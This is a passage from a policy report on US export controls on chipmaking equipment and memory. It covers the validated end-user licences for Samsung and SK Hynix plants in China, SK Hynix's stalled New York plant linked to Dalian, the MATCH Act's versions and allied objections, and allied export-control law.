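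Most of the argument was over the word "materially". The department's draft rule of March 2023 set the limit at 5% of a plant's capacity. The South Korean government asked it to reconsider, and South Korean industry wanted 10%. The final rule, in September 2023, kept the 5% but counted only growth from adding a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space. It also measured capacity in wafers, so a plant processing 100,000 wafers a month could add up to 5,000 in new space and also upgrade its machines to get more memory from each wafer.

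In December 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion for its factories in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. SK Hynix's award, at least, is so small that having to repay it would do little to deter a profitable expansion in China. The company needs American machines far more than the subsidy, so export licences restrain it more.

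### The HBM controls of December 2024

Until the end of 2024 South Korean firms could sell HBM to Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List. The December 2024 rule ended most of that trade. It covers HBM by "memory bandwidth density", the rate at which a stack moves data divided by its area, and requires a licence above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Samsung's HBM2E, an older type that Chinese chip designers were buying, moves about 410 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 110 square millimetres:

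410 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.7

That is nearly twice the threshold, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The rule also applied to HBM made abroad with American tools, so Samsung could not avoid it by shipping from South Korea.

Samsung had more to lose than SK Hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia. In August 2024 an unnamed source told Reuters that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Some of those sales were to Chinese companies stockpiling before the rule, so China's usual share was probably lower.

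Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the package as made "in concert with our allies and partners", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but South Korea was not on the list of countries exempt from the new equipment rules. Its trade ministry publicly predicted that the effect on South Korean industry would be limited and promised to discuss companies' difficulties with Washington. It did not publicly demand compensation for Samsung's lost sales.

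This mild response has two plausible explanations. HBM was in short supply, so Samsung could hope to sell its output elsewhere once it had qualified newer versions with American customers. Samsung also had a factory in Xi'an, and a public fight over HBM might have endangered its VEU status. If Seoul kept quiet to protect the factories, that protection lasted less than nine months.

The rule left open one large route for South Korean memory to reach China. It controls HBM shipped by itself, but HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the processor's rules. When Washington let Nvidia sell H200s to Chinese buyers in 2026, it therefore allowed the memory inside them too, though a Chinese firm designing a competing chip still could not buy the same memory.

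### Revocation and annual licences

On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would end the exemption. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), calls VEU status a "Biden-era loophole", though the Wuxi factory had held it since Obama's first term. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, objected particularly to loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. No American-owned factory in China had the same exemption, and Micron competes with both South Korean firms.

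BIS said it intended to license what the former VEU plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to "expand capacity or upgrade technology". This policy was stricter than the subsidy rule, which had allowed upgrades.

The announcement came four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met Trump in Washington, and a month after Seoul promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Neither the meeting nor the promise preserved the exemption. The South Korean industry ministry said it would keep negotiating to reduce the harm, and that it had stressed to the Commerce Department that stable operation of the plants mattered to the world's chip supply.

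The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from the validated end-user list with effect from 31 December. The bureau expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, which it estimated would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour each. The main worry was delay, because a single missing machine can hold up a production line and a supplier cannot ship the machine until the licence arrives.

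The two governments settled on annual licences, a less cumbersome arrangement. Washington granted them to Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026, sources told Reuters on 30 December, the day before the companies' existing status expired (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC received one for its Nanjing factory and said its suppliers would not need individual licences, according to *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025). If the South Korean licences work the same way, Samsung and SK Hynix avoided most of those 1,000 applications. But they have to apply again every year, and the licences cap how much equipment they may bring in.

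| Start | Permission | What it allowed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Temporary authorisation | Current production | One year |
| October 2023 | Broader VEU status for Xi'an and Wuxi | Nearly all equipment for NAND or DRAM, including for expansion | No EUV; no end date |
| January 2026 | Annual licences | Equipment to run existing plants | Quantity caps; in principle no expansion or upgrades; one year |

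### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's NAND business, including the Dalian plant, for $9 billion, and completed the purchase in stages up to 2025. It put the business into Solidigm, a California company that sells storage drives to data centres. Mod B, a second building at Dalian, dates from 2023. SK Hynix never finished equipping it because the memory market was weak that year, and the building still has room for more machines, according to *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* (Kwon, 2026). The plant uses tools from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.

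By 2026 memory was scarce and NAND prices were high, and Solidigm wanted to fill the space. It could also offer Washington two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion and possibly $100 billion over time. Reuters reported in October that Solidigm had made the American factory conditional on approval to ship equipment to Dalian.

Here the ally's company would have made the side payment to Washington in exchange for an exemption. This is also the best documented case of its kind, because the proposal had a site, an amount and named officials on both sides, whereas the American offer to help Japan secure minerals has no published price. Still, most of the terms come from unnamed sources, and SK Hynix never publicly confirmed that it had linked the two projects.

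The fullest account is *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler in late August. A person familiar with the meeting thought the officials seemed excited about the investment and eager to work something out. Over the next two months, Solidigm executives met department officials nearly ten times and redrafted their licence applications with the department's help. But in late October Kessler repeated that he did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade capacity, though he did not formally refuse the applications.

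The two sides disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argued that it was only installing machines in a cleanroom it had built in 2023, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That argument resembles the subsidy rule's test, which is whether a company adds physical space. The Commerce Department appeared to be looking at output, and a cleanroom can't produce memory until machines are installed.

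The department had the stronger argument, because SK Hynix needed Dalian to produce more. The company told Reuters that it was not pursuing an increase in capacity and was installing equipment in Mod B with American approval. But according to Reuters' sources, it argued for the licence by saying that higher production in Dalian would help pay for New York. The new machines could raise that money only by increasing the plant's output or improving its products, and BIS had said it would license neither. SK Hynix was therefore asking for an exception to the policy, and it might have done better to request one openly.

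SK Hynix would also have needed a waiver from the Treasury Department to buy the tools, because American rules restrict investment in advanced Chinese chip production. The rules may have applied to SK Hynix because it owned the plant through an American subsidiary. Treasury officials replied that they would wait to see what the Commerce Department did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought the White House would ultimately decide.

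Delay could have cost Solidigm a federal tax credit for new chip factories, which was due to expire at the end of 2026. At its current rate of 35%, the credit could have been worth more than $15 billion on a $45 billion project if nearly all the spending qualified. The Commerce Department faced no such deadline and could let the proposal lapse without refusing it.

Solidigm also had trouble raising the money for a factory in New York. SK Hynix had considered listing the subsidiary on the American stock market but suspended the plan on 23 October, citing market conditions. Officials in Seoul wanted SK Hynix to keep its access to Dalian, but they had warned that a listing could harm the company's shareholders.

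Solidigm dropped the New York project on 4 December 2026, while the extra licences for Dalian were still pending, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Solidigm had ended its option to lease the land, and the county executive, Anthony Picente, told reporters that Solidigm still needed licences, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The company says it is still looking at sites around the world.

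Solidigm might have withdrawn even if Washington had granted the licences, because the NAND market was weakening. Prices fell across all product lines in November, TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027, and one of Reuters' sources said that the slowdown had contributed to the decision. The withdrawal therefore does not clearly show that Washington turned down $45 billion to keep some etching and deposition machines out of Dalian.

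Still, the offer did not visibly change Kessler's position in more than three months, although the simple bargaining account predicts that it would. One reason may be that Washington expected other South Korean investment anyway. SK Hynix is already building its HBM packaging plant in Indiana and has discussed leasing part of Intel's planned factory in Ohio, as Kwon reports. Those projects matter more for AI than a NAND plant would, and there is no sign that SK Hynix made them depend on Dalian. The company was therefore threatening to withhold the investment that Washington could most easily do without.

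### How the companies hedge

Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing equipment spending at their NAND plants in China through 2027, even though their future access to Western tools is becoming less predictable, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. Upgrading while they still can resembles stockpiling, except that the companies are putting the machines straight into use.

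BIS had said it would not license upgrades. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper summarising a Reuters report of 21 October, reports that Samsung confirmed it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington, and that SK Hynix said it was installing equipment at Dalian with American agreement. Neither company gave details. BIS may be applying its policy less strictly than it announced. Alternatively, the firms may be using machines they received before 2026, or replacing worn-out tools with newer models that perform better. Licensing officers would find such replacements hard to prevent, because toolmakers eventually stop selling the old models.

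The analysts Reuters interviewed gave commercial reasons for the upgrades, including Chinese competition and demand from AI. Samsung and SK Hynix would probably have modernised without export controls, though perhaps on a different schedule.

Buying Chinese machines would be a different kind of hedge, and it is technically more realistic for NAND than for most advanced chips. Manufacturers increase the capacity of NAND mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a great deal of deposition and etching, the two steps where Chinese toolmakers have gained the most ground. A South Korean company has good reason to test Chinese tools in Xi'an or Dalian even if it never orders many, because a tested alternative would strengthen its bargaining position with both Washington and its American suppliers.

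But testing Chinese equipment doesn't mean the companies will rely on it, and they have a strong reason to keep it out of their other factories. In July 2026, Lillian Chen reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* that Samsung and SK Hynix were gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other alternatives, in case Washington tightened its controls. They may end up with two supply chains, one that satisfies Washington and another that keeps their Chinese plants running if American licences stop.

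### More control, or a push toward Chinese suppliers?

Annual licences give Washington more control in the short term. Under VEU status, American officials had no routine chance to refuse a shipment. Now they see each year's equipment list in advance and can cut quantities. IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools* describes this as more direct oversight. Officials can also raise other matters at renewal. In early November 2026 SK Hynix was negotiating its 2027 licence to maintain Dalian alongside its request to fill Mod B, so it had to worry that pressing too hard for the expansion might endanger the licence for the machines it already had.

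The opposing view is that this control will weaken as the companies adapt. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the same companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. He notes that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, used the Dalian dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Beijing also wants them to buy Chinese tools. The factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian would be demanding customers with long experience of running the best American machines, and what Chinese toolmakers learned there could help them sell to Chinese memory firms.

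So far, there is better evidence for greater control than for a large shift to Chinese equipment. The quantity caps exist and Mod B still has empty space, while the shift remains a prediction. One year of annual licences is a weak test, though, because factories replace their machines slowly. The risk of a shift also depends on how Washington uses the licences. A company that expects a routine renewal each December has little reason to replace Lam Research with an unproven Chinese supplier, but one that expects the caps to shrink every year has to start testing replacements well before it needs them.

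Washington's control over South Korean factories in China affects storage chips and ordinary DRAM. It matters for AI computing mainly because it gives Washington leverage over the companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington would lose some of that leverage if those companies closed their Chinese plants or learned to run them without American tools.

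## Can Washington overrule its allies instead of paying them?

Washington can probably overrule its allies as long as their machines depend on American components and technology, but doing so would give allied companies a reason to reduce that dependence. The United States already claims authority over certain chipmaking machines from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, but exempts the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would override that exemption unless the two governments adopt equivalent controls.

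### The December 2024 rule

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more foreign direct product rules, extending its controls to many foreign-made chipmaking machines that its 2022 rules had not covered.

One rule covers certain advanced tools when the exporter knows they are going to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools, including some older ones, when the buyer's entry on the Entity List has a special marking. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 16 organisations with this marking, nine of them new to the list.

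A foreign machine can fall under these rules if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the machine contains a chip from a factory that did. The chip test is very easy to meet, because a modern etching machine has many chips in its motors, sensors and power supplies, and nearly every chip factory uses American tools. The package also added eight entries to the American control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

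BIS then exempted shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, most other EU members and Britain. It meant to leave comparable controls to these allies, and the Netherlands and Japan had already begun to enact them. The five countries left out of the exemption had no comparable national controls.

Washington probably had another reason not to exempt Singapore and Malaysia. American toolmakers have large factories there, so an exemption would have let Applied Materials or Lam Research use those factories to supply China with tools they could not ship from California.

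The exemption also went to the countries with more bargaining power. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that nobody else can replace, and Washington wanted more from both. South Korea's toolmakers are easier to replace, and its memory companies needed American permission to run their Chinese plants. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Netherlands and Japan had also already adopted controls.

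BIS can remove a country from the exempt list by issuing a new regulation, so Dutch and Japanese companies have been exporting since 2024 under an exemption that Washington could withdraw without asking Congress. Under the MATCH Act, Congress would set the date for withdrawing it.

### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. The original text first requires the Commerce and State departments to draw up two lists within 60 days of enactment.

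The first is a list of machines and components that no "country of concern", chiefly China, makes in high volume and to the standard of the world's market leader. Some items go on it automatically, including all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That wording rules out the overlay test, which the Dutch government used in 2023 to leave two of ASML's older models out of its controls.

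The second list covers plants in China that make advanced chips, and any plant that has ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong, or a Chinese toolmaker. CXMT would therefore lose the protection it gained when Washington left it off the Entity List in 2024. Existing foreign-owned plants in China are exempt while they remain foreign-owned, so Samsung and SK Hynix would still negotiate their annual licences under the bill.

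American officials then have 150 days from enactment to persuade each allied supplier to control the listed machines countrywide and to refuse licences for exports to the listed factories and for servicing there. The ally can use different legal means if they have "the same practical effect".

On day 150 the departments must either certify that all allied suppliers have complied or give Congress the names of those that have not. If any have not complied, the departments must then extend American controls to machines from the countries they named.

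Those controls legally reach further than the 2024 rule. They cover foreign products with any controlled American content, as well as products containing chips that are "presumptively" designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. In practice, the presumption would require ASML to show that the chips in its machines were designed and made without American tools. Officials could also act indirectly, by restricting what a foreign toolmaker does with the American components it buys.

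Servicing at the listed factories would need an American licence, which officials would refuse. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training, troubleshooting and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance", whether done remotely or in person. A video call between an engineer in the Netherlands and a technician in Shanghai could count as servicing.

The departments may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defense and energy agree. To do so, they must certify that the allied government is taking concrete steps toward equivalent controls and that the extension serves national security "despite the risk that countries of concern may take advantage of the delay" to stockpile equipment. They must also report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Congress would thus acknowledge in law that giving allies more time, the concession they have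 most often won, carries this risk.

An ally that complies later can get its companies released from the American controls. The departments "may" lift the controls, but they "shall" reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has since weakened its own rules. The act expires after five years.

### How the versions differ

Senators Pete Ricketts (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote its own bill nine days later, using the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) as its base text. In June, Baumgartner filed another version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

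| Provision | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House committee, 22 April | House amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment review due | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Export licences | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
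| Servicing at listed factories | Denied | Denied | Licence required | Licence required |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Senate text would give allies until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The committee text would give them until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. The longest possible delay has grown from eight months to almost ten, which benefits toolmakers and any Chinese factory that wants to order before the deadline.

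The Senate version is less automatic. Before extending controls to a country, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could delay that certification. It would be ignoring its duty to certify one way or the other, but controls would not take effect by default, whereas under the House text they would.

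The Senate text also describes a diplomatic agreement, reached partly through "positive incentives", as the most sustainable route. Under the House versions, officials would assess incentives, but none of the versions funds them, so any money to pay an ally would have to come from elsewhere.

The committee added a provision that lets Washington reimpose controls if an ally weakens its own "through licensing administration policies or practices", even if the written rule stays the same. Dutch and Japanese policy both depend heavily on how officials use their discretion over individual licences, and this clause would put that discretion under American review.

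It also protected American companies more explicitly. Officials may not use the extension in a way that harms American firms' technological lead over allied firms. Under another clause, the act does not direct Washington to restrict its own firms when allied rules lack the same practical effect. This is hard to reconcile with a separate instruction to tighten controls on American equipment by day 240. It may also weaken the bill diplomatically by giving allies grounds to suspect a commercial scheme.

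If Washington overrules an ally, BIS must write to the chief executives of the affected companies to describe their obligations and the penalties. Under American law, a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

The June text is a little easier on allies. It requires officials to consult them when choosing which equipment to control, and it allows officials to submit their certifications to Congress confidentially. A Dutch or Japanese minister might find it easier to give way if no public document recorded the concession.

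### The case for the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors often make security and commercial arguments together. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these machines "China can't make their own chips", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He exaggerates, since Chinese firms make many kinds of chips with tools they already own, but his claim is closer to the truth for the most advanced chips.

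Ricketts argued that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named firms, and that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies. He concluded that the present arrangement "puts American companies last" (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, Representative Bill Huizenga, whose subcommittee oversees export controls, put more weight on China's use of American and allied machines to modernise its military.

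The two arguments support the same bill but would not always support the same policy. Washington could also put American and Japanese toolmakers on equal terms by letting Lam Research and Applied Materials sell as freely as their Japanese competitors do, but someone worried about Chinese military chips would think that a poor solution.

Some specialists support the bill too. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Goodlander's office, includes an endorsement from Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, the Georgetown centre. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the bill would close "the allied gap" in chip controls. The gap is real, but whether a deadline is the best way to close it is disputed.

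### The case against it

The Dutch government has called the bill "unacceptable between partners". It maintains, as it did over ASML's older machines in 2024, that the Netherlands decides what Dutch companies may export. Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some want European measures to protect ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on DIGITIMES.

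ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, according to the same report. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). If China's share is still a fifth by then, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business.

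The Dutch government could agree to the earlier demands at little cost to ASML, but any minister would find it hard to accept a loss of this size without something in return.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected in early December that allies should settle export controls through consultation and not impose them on one another. In reply, the White House told European governments only that Congress was acting on its own, according to a senior European official whom 葉 cites.

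That answer may be accurate, but it is also useful, because a president who can blame Congress may be able to ask allies for more while appearing sympathetic. It also leaves the allies unsure whom to negotiate with, since concessions to the Commerce Department would gain them little if Congress passed the bill anyway.

The bill would limit the administration as well as the allies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes it as a transfer of power from the Commerce Department to statute. A threat fixed by law is more credible than one officials can withdraw, since no president could trade it for a better tariff deal. But it would also prevent officials from rewarding partial cooperation. If the Dutch government offered to end servicing at only the ten most worrying factories, the Commerce Department might consider that a good bargain and still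 have to overrule the Dutch.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July on a mostly party-line vote, while the Senate's was stalled. By December, supporters were trying to attach the Act to the final defence bill, which Congress usually passes by the end of the year.

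IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it needed amending, which might delay it until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it. He and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had promised to do "everything in their power" to have it scrapped, a firmer position than Jetten took in September, when he expected a workable agreement.

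If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The allies would still face the threat in 2027, perhaps in a narrower form, because Gallego objects to the bill's breadth, not its purpose, and expects enough support for further limits on chip technology. Suspicions that smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to China have also hardened attitudes in Congress.

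### Would the controls work technically?

The content threshold is now zero, so Washington can block the sale of a machine that can't run without American parts, even if those parts are a small share of its value. Under this threshold, the audit that found no legal way to block ASML's EUV sale would have found one.

American components are essential to ASML. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, develops and makes the light sources for ASML's DUV machines. The House committee's text lists DUV light sources among the components that officials must consider, along with optics, lasers, electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer in place) and the power generators used in etching and deposition. An American ban on using a Cymer light source in a machine for China would stop the sale even if Dutch law allowed it.

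ASML also has employees, factories and major customers in the United States, so it could not ignore American penalties, and neither could Tokyo Electron. The threat therefore looks technically sound for new machines.

Servicing is harder to police than exports, because American officials can see whether a lithography machine has left the Netherlands but can much less easily tell whether an engineer has answered a question by phone. Chinese factories also have their own technicians and stocks of spare parts, and to some extent they can take one machine apart to repair another. A servicing ban would still hurt them over time, because the machines need calibration and replacement parts that only the maker can supply properly.

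*Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous explainer, cites an estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS that China's immersion machines would degrade within about a year without servicing. If that is roughly right, the bill's timetable matters a lot, because a factory with eight to ten months' warning could buy many of the parts it would need for the first year of the ban.

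ASML's warning that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking is plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms have been gaining ground and would gain customers. It is less persuasive for lithography, because China has had strong reasons to build its own immersion machines since at least 2022 and has had little success. According to the explainer, analysts expect no Chinese equivalent before about 2030. Extra demand would help SMEE raise money and find factories willing to test its machines, but a lack of demand does not seem to be what has held it back.

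### Would allied companies remove American parts?

A company that fears American jurisdiction can try to design its products to fall outside it. After Washington put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, for example, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

A lithography machine would be a much harder case. ASML might buy light sources from the Japanese company Gigaphoton instead of its own subsidiary, Cymer, but it would be abandoning part of its business and redesigning a machine that customers have spent years tuning. Moving Cymer's production to the Netherlands would not be enough, because a light source made there with American technology could still be a foreign direct product.

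Chips are the larger obstacle. To escape the bill completely, ASML would need every chip in its machines to come from a factory that used no American tools or software. No such factory can supply the full range today. The companies closest to building one are Chinese, and Washington would have other objections to a Dutch machine that relied on Chinese chips.

But partial removal could still be worthwhile. Washington has power over a foreign machine through a legal claim, which it enforces with fines, prosecutions and access to the American market, and through physical control of a component the machine needs. Replacing American components does little to weaken the legal claim, but it removes the physical control. The foreign company could then keep producing during a dispute, and its government could more realistically tell it to ignore an American order.

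No allied toolmaker appears to have announced a programme of this kind. That is weak evidence that none is planned, since a company planning one would have good reason to keep quiet while Congress was debating the bill. Samsung and SK Hynix are already replacing some Chinese tools to guard against American rules, so chip companies will change suppliers for political reasons when the substitutes are good enough.

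Redesigning and requalifying a complex machine can take most of five years, so a company might finish just as the House version of the law expired. The Senate version has no end date, which would give the company more reason to start. Each new American rule adds a smaller incentive, because it raises the value of a supplier that Washington can't reach.

### What overruling does to the price

The invented example from earlier shows both the attraction of the threat and its limits. With its figures, the payment an ally needs is

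P = 1,100 − 300 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

in millions of dollars a year, where p is the chance that Washington overrules it, 1,100 is its cost of joining, 300 its security gain and 1,000 the damage from being overruled. At a 40% chance the payment is $520 million. If the MATCH Act made it certain, the payment would fall to $100 million.

It would not fall to zero, because in this example joining leaves the ally slightly worse off than being overruled. China has less reason to punish a government that Washington has overruled than one that chose to restrict its own companies. A cautious Dutch minister might therefore protest loudly, let the deadline pass and tell Beijing that the decision was not the Netherlands' to make. Washington would get its control but would have to enforce it alone.

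The threat becomes less effective if companies respond by removing American parts. Suppose that after some years of this, Washington had only an even chance of enforcing its order. The payment would rise to $450 million, more than four times the amount when enforcement was certain. The example doesn't measure how likely this is, but it shows that a low price now could lead to a higher one later.

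Experience so far favours limited threats. The Dutch put ASML's older immersion machines under their own licensing after Washington had claimed authority over their export, and the Netherlands and Japan both proposed new controls the month after Washington exempted them from its 2024 rules. Other motives may have contributed, but in each case the ally could keep control of licensing by doing roughly what Washington wanted.

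The MATCH Act offers allies a similar deal on worse terms. An ally that complied would still issue its own licences, but it would have to presume that each application should be refused, and American officials would check how it used its discretion. The Dutch would have less reason to tighten a rule to keep licensing decisions in The Hague if Washington had already settled most of them.

Washington also can't compel some kinds of help from its allies by rule. A foreign direct product rule can forbid ASML to ship a machine, but it can't make Dutch customs officers search for diverted parts or Japanese officials share what they know about a Chinese buyer. Norwegian police gave that kind of help in the Toshiba case. An ally has little reason to volunteer such help when Washington has just overruled it.

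## What do export-control law and trade cases allow?

Dutch and Japanese law already let ministers restrict the machines that worried Washington, so legal obstacles explain little of the delay in controlling new equipment. They explain more of why the allies have not taken other steps, such as blacklisting Chinese chipmakers or barring their own engineers from working for them. World trade rules forbid most export restrictions but make an exception for security. The United States can also avoid an adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members and so cannot hear the case.

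### What allied law permits

In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compared the powers that governments held in March 2025 to control items, end users, end uses and services. A services control forbids people or companies from doing certain work for foreign customers, even if the goods involved need no licence.

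| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add items that no multilateral regime lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since August 2024, if partner countries also control them |
| Blacklist end users | On broad security and foreign-policy grounds | Only through EU sanctions | For weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | For UN sanctions |
| Control end uses | Includes advanced chipmaking | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses | Mass-destruction weapons |
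| Control services | Includes support for advanced chipmaking | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses | Mass-destruction weapons | Mass-destruction weapons |
| Control goods made abroad with national technology | Yes | No | No | No |

The Netherlands and Japan wrote their 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment under existing laws, so neither had to wait for a new statute. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the government control exports that could obstruct international peace and security.

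South Korea did have a legal obstacle, because its Foreign Trade Act tied the national control list to the international regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto. An August 2024 amendment also allowed controls based on "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which may cover a deal among a few countries. Seoul had still not used the new power for advanced chip technology by March 2025. The delay is only weak evidence that the law was not the sole obstacle, since seven months is a short time and the president's declaration of martial law that December had thrown South Korean politics into turmoil.

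The gap is wider for controls on end users. Dutch officials can refuse a licence for a listed machine because they distrust the buyer, but they can't normally require a licence for an unlisted pump just because it is going to SMIC. The EU could sanction SMIC, but every member government would have to agree. Japan keeps a list of suspect foreign buyers and added 42 names in January 2025, but the list concerns weapons programmes. Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly placed Chinese AI or chip companies under end-user controls.

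Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list in June 2025. That October, Japan widened its controls on unlisted goods to catch more exports that could help a buyer make conventional weapons. Japan's change could stop a sale to a chip factory with a known military customer, but it doesn't treat advanced chipmaking as a military use in itself.

The law leaves the most room for argument over services. BIS justified its 2022 limits on American engineers by arguing that work on advanced chip production in China "could involve 'support'" for weapons of mass destruction. The limits apply even to work on uncontrolled European machines, which Dutch engineers can generally do freely. Allied laws also restrict services connected with such weapons, but allied governments don't interpret them as covering chip production. Allen and Goldston call this interpretation a political choice.

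They have some evidence for that view. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had thought would need new laws. But a company would find it easier to challenge a ban on chip services in China than one on trade with a country waging war in Europe. The EU rule also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, but lawyers can dispute whether China counts, because the EU's embargo on it rests on a political declaration from 1989.

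The services gap matters less for ASML's newer machines, because the Dutch rules already cover the parts, software and technology for them. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for machines in China. If the allegation is right, the government could do this without a services control. The gap is widest for unlisted equipment and for engineers who take their skills to a Chinese employer.

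South Korea can also stop such transfers under a law that requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies", even where there is no military connection. The law protects South Korean industry from competitors, and the government has used it to keep chip technology out of China. So a government without a suitable export control may still be able to block some transfers under another law.

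### How one country's control spreads in Europe

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of controlled goods but leaves licensing to national officials, so a government could, in principle, approve every application it received.

A member state that adds its own controls under Article 9, as the Netherlands did in 2023, must notify the European Commission, which publishes them. Article 10 then lets another member state require a licence for the same goods if its officials tell the exporter that the goods may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. For example, if a German company planned to sell China an inspection tool on the Dutch list, German officials who knew about the sale and wanted to stop it could do so without first writing a German rule.

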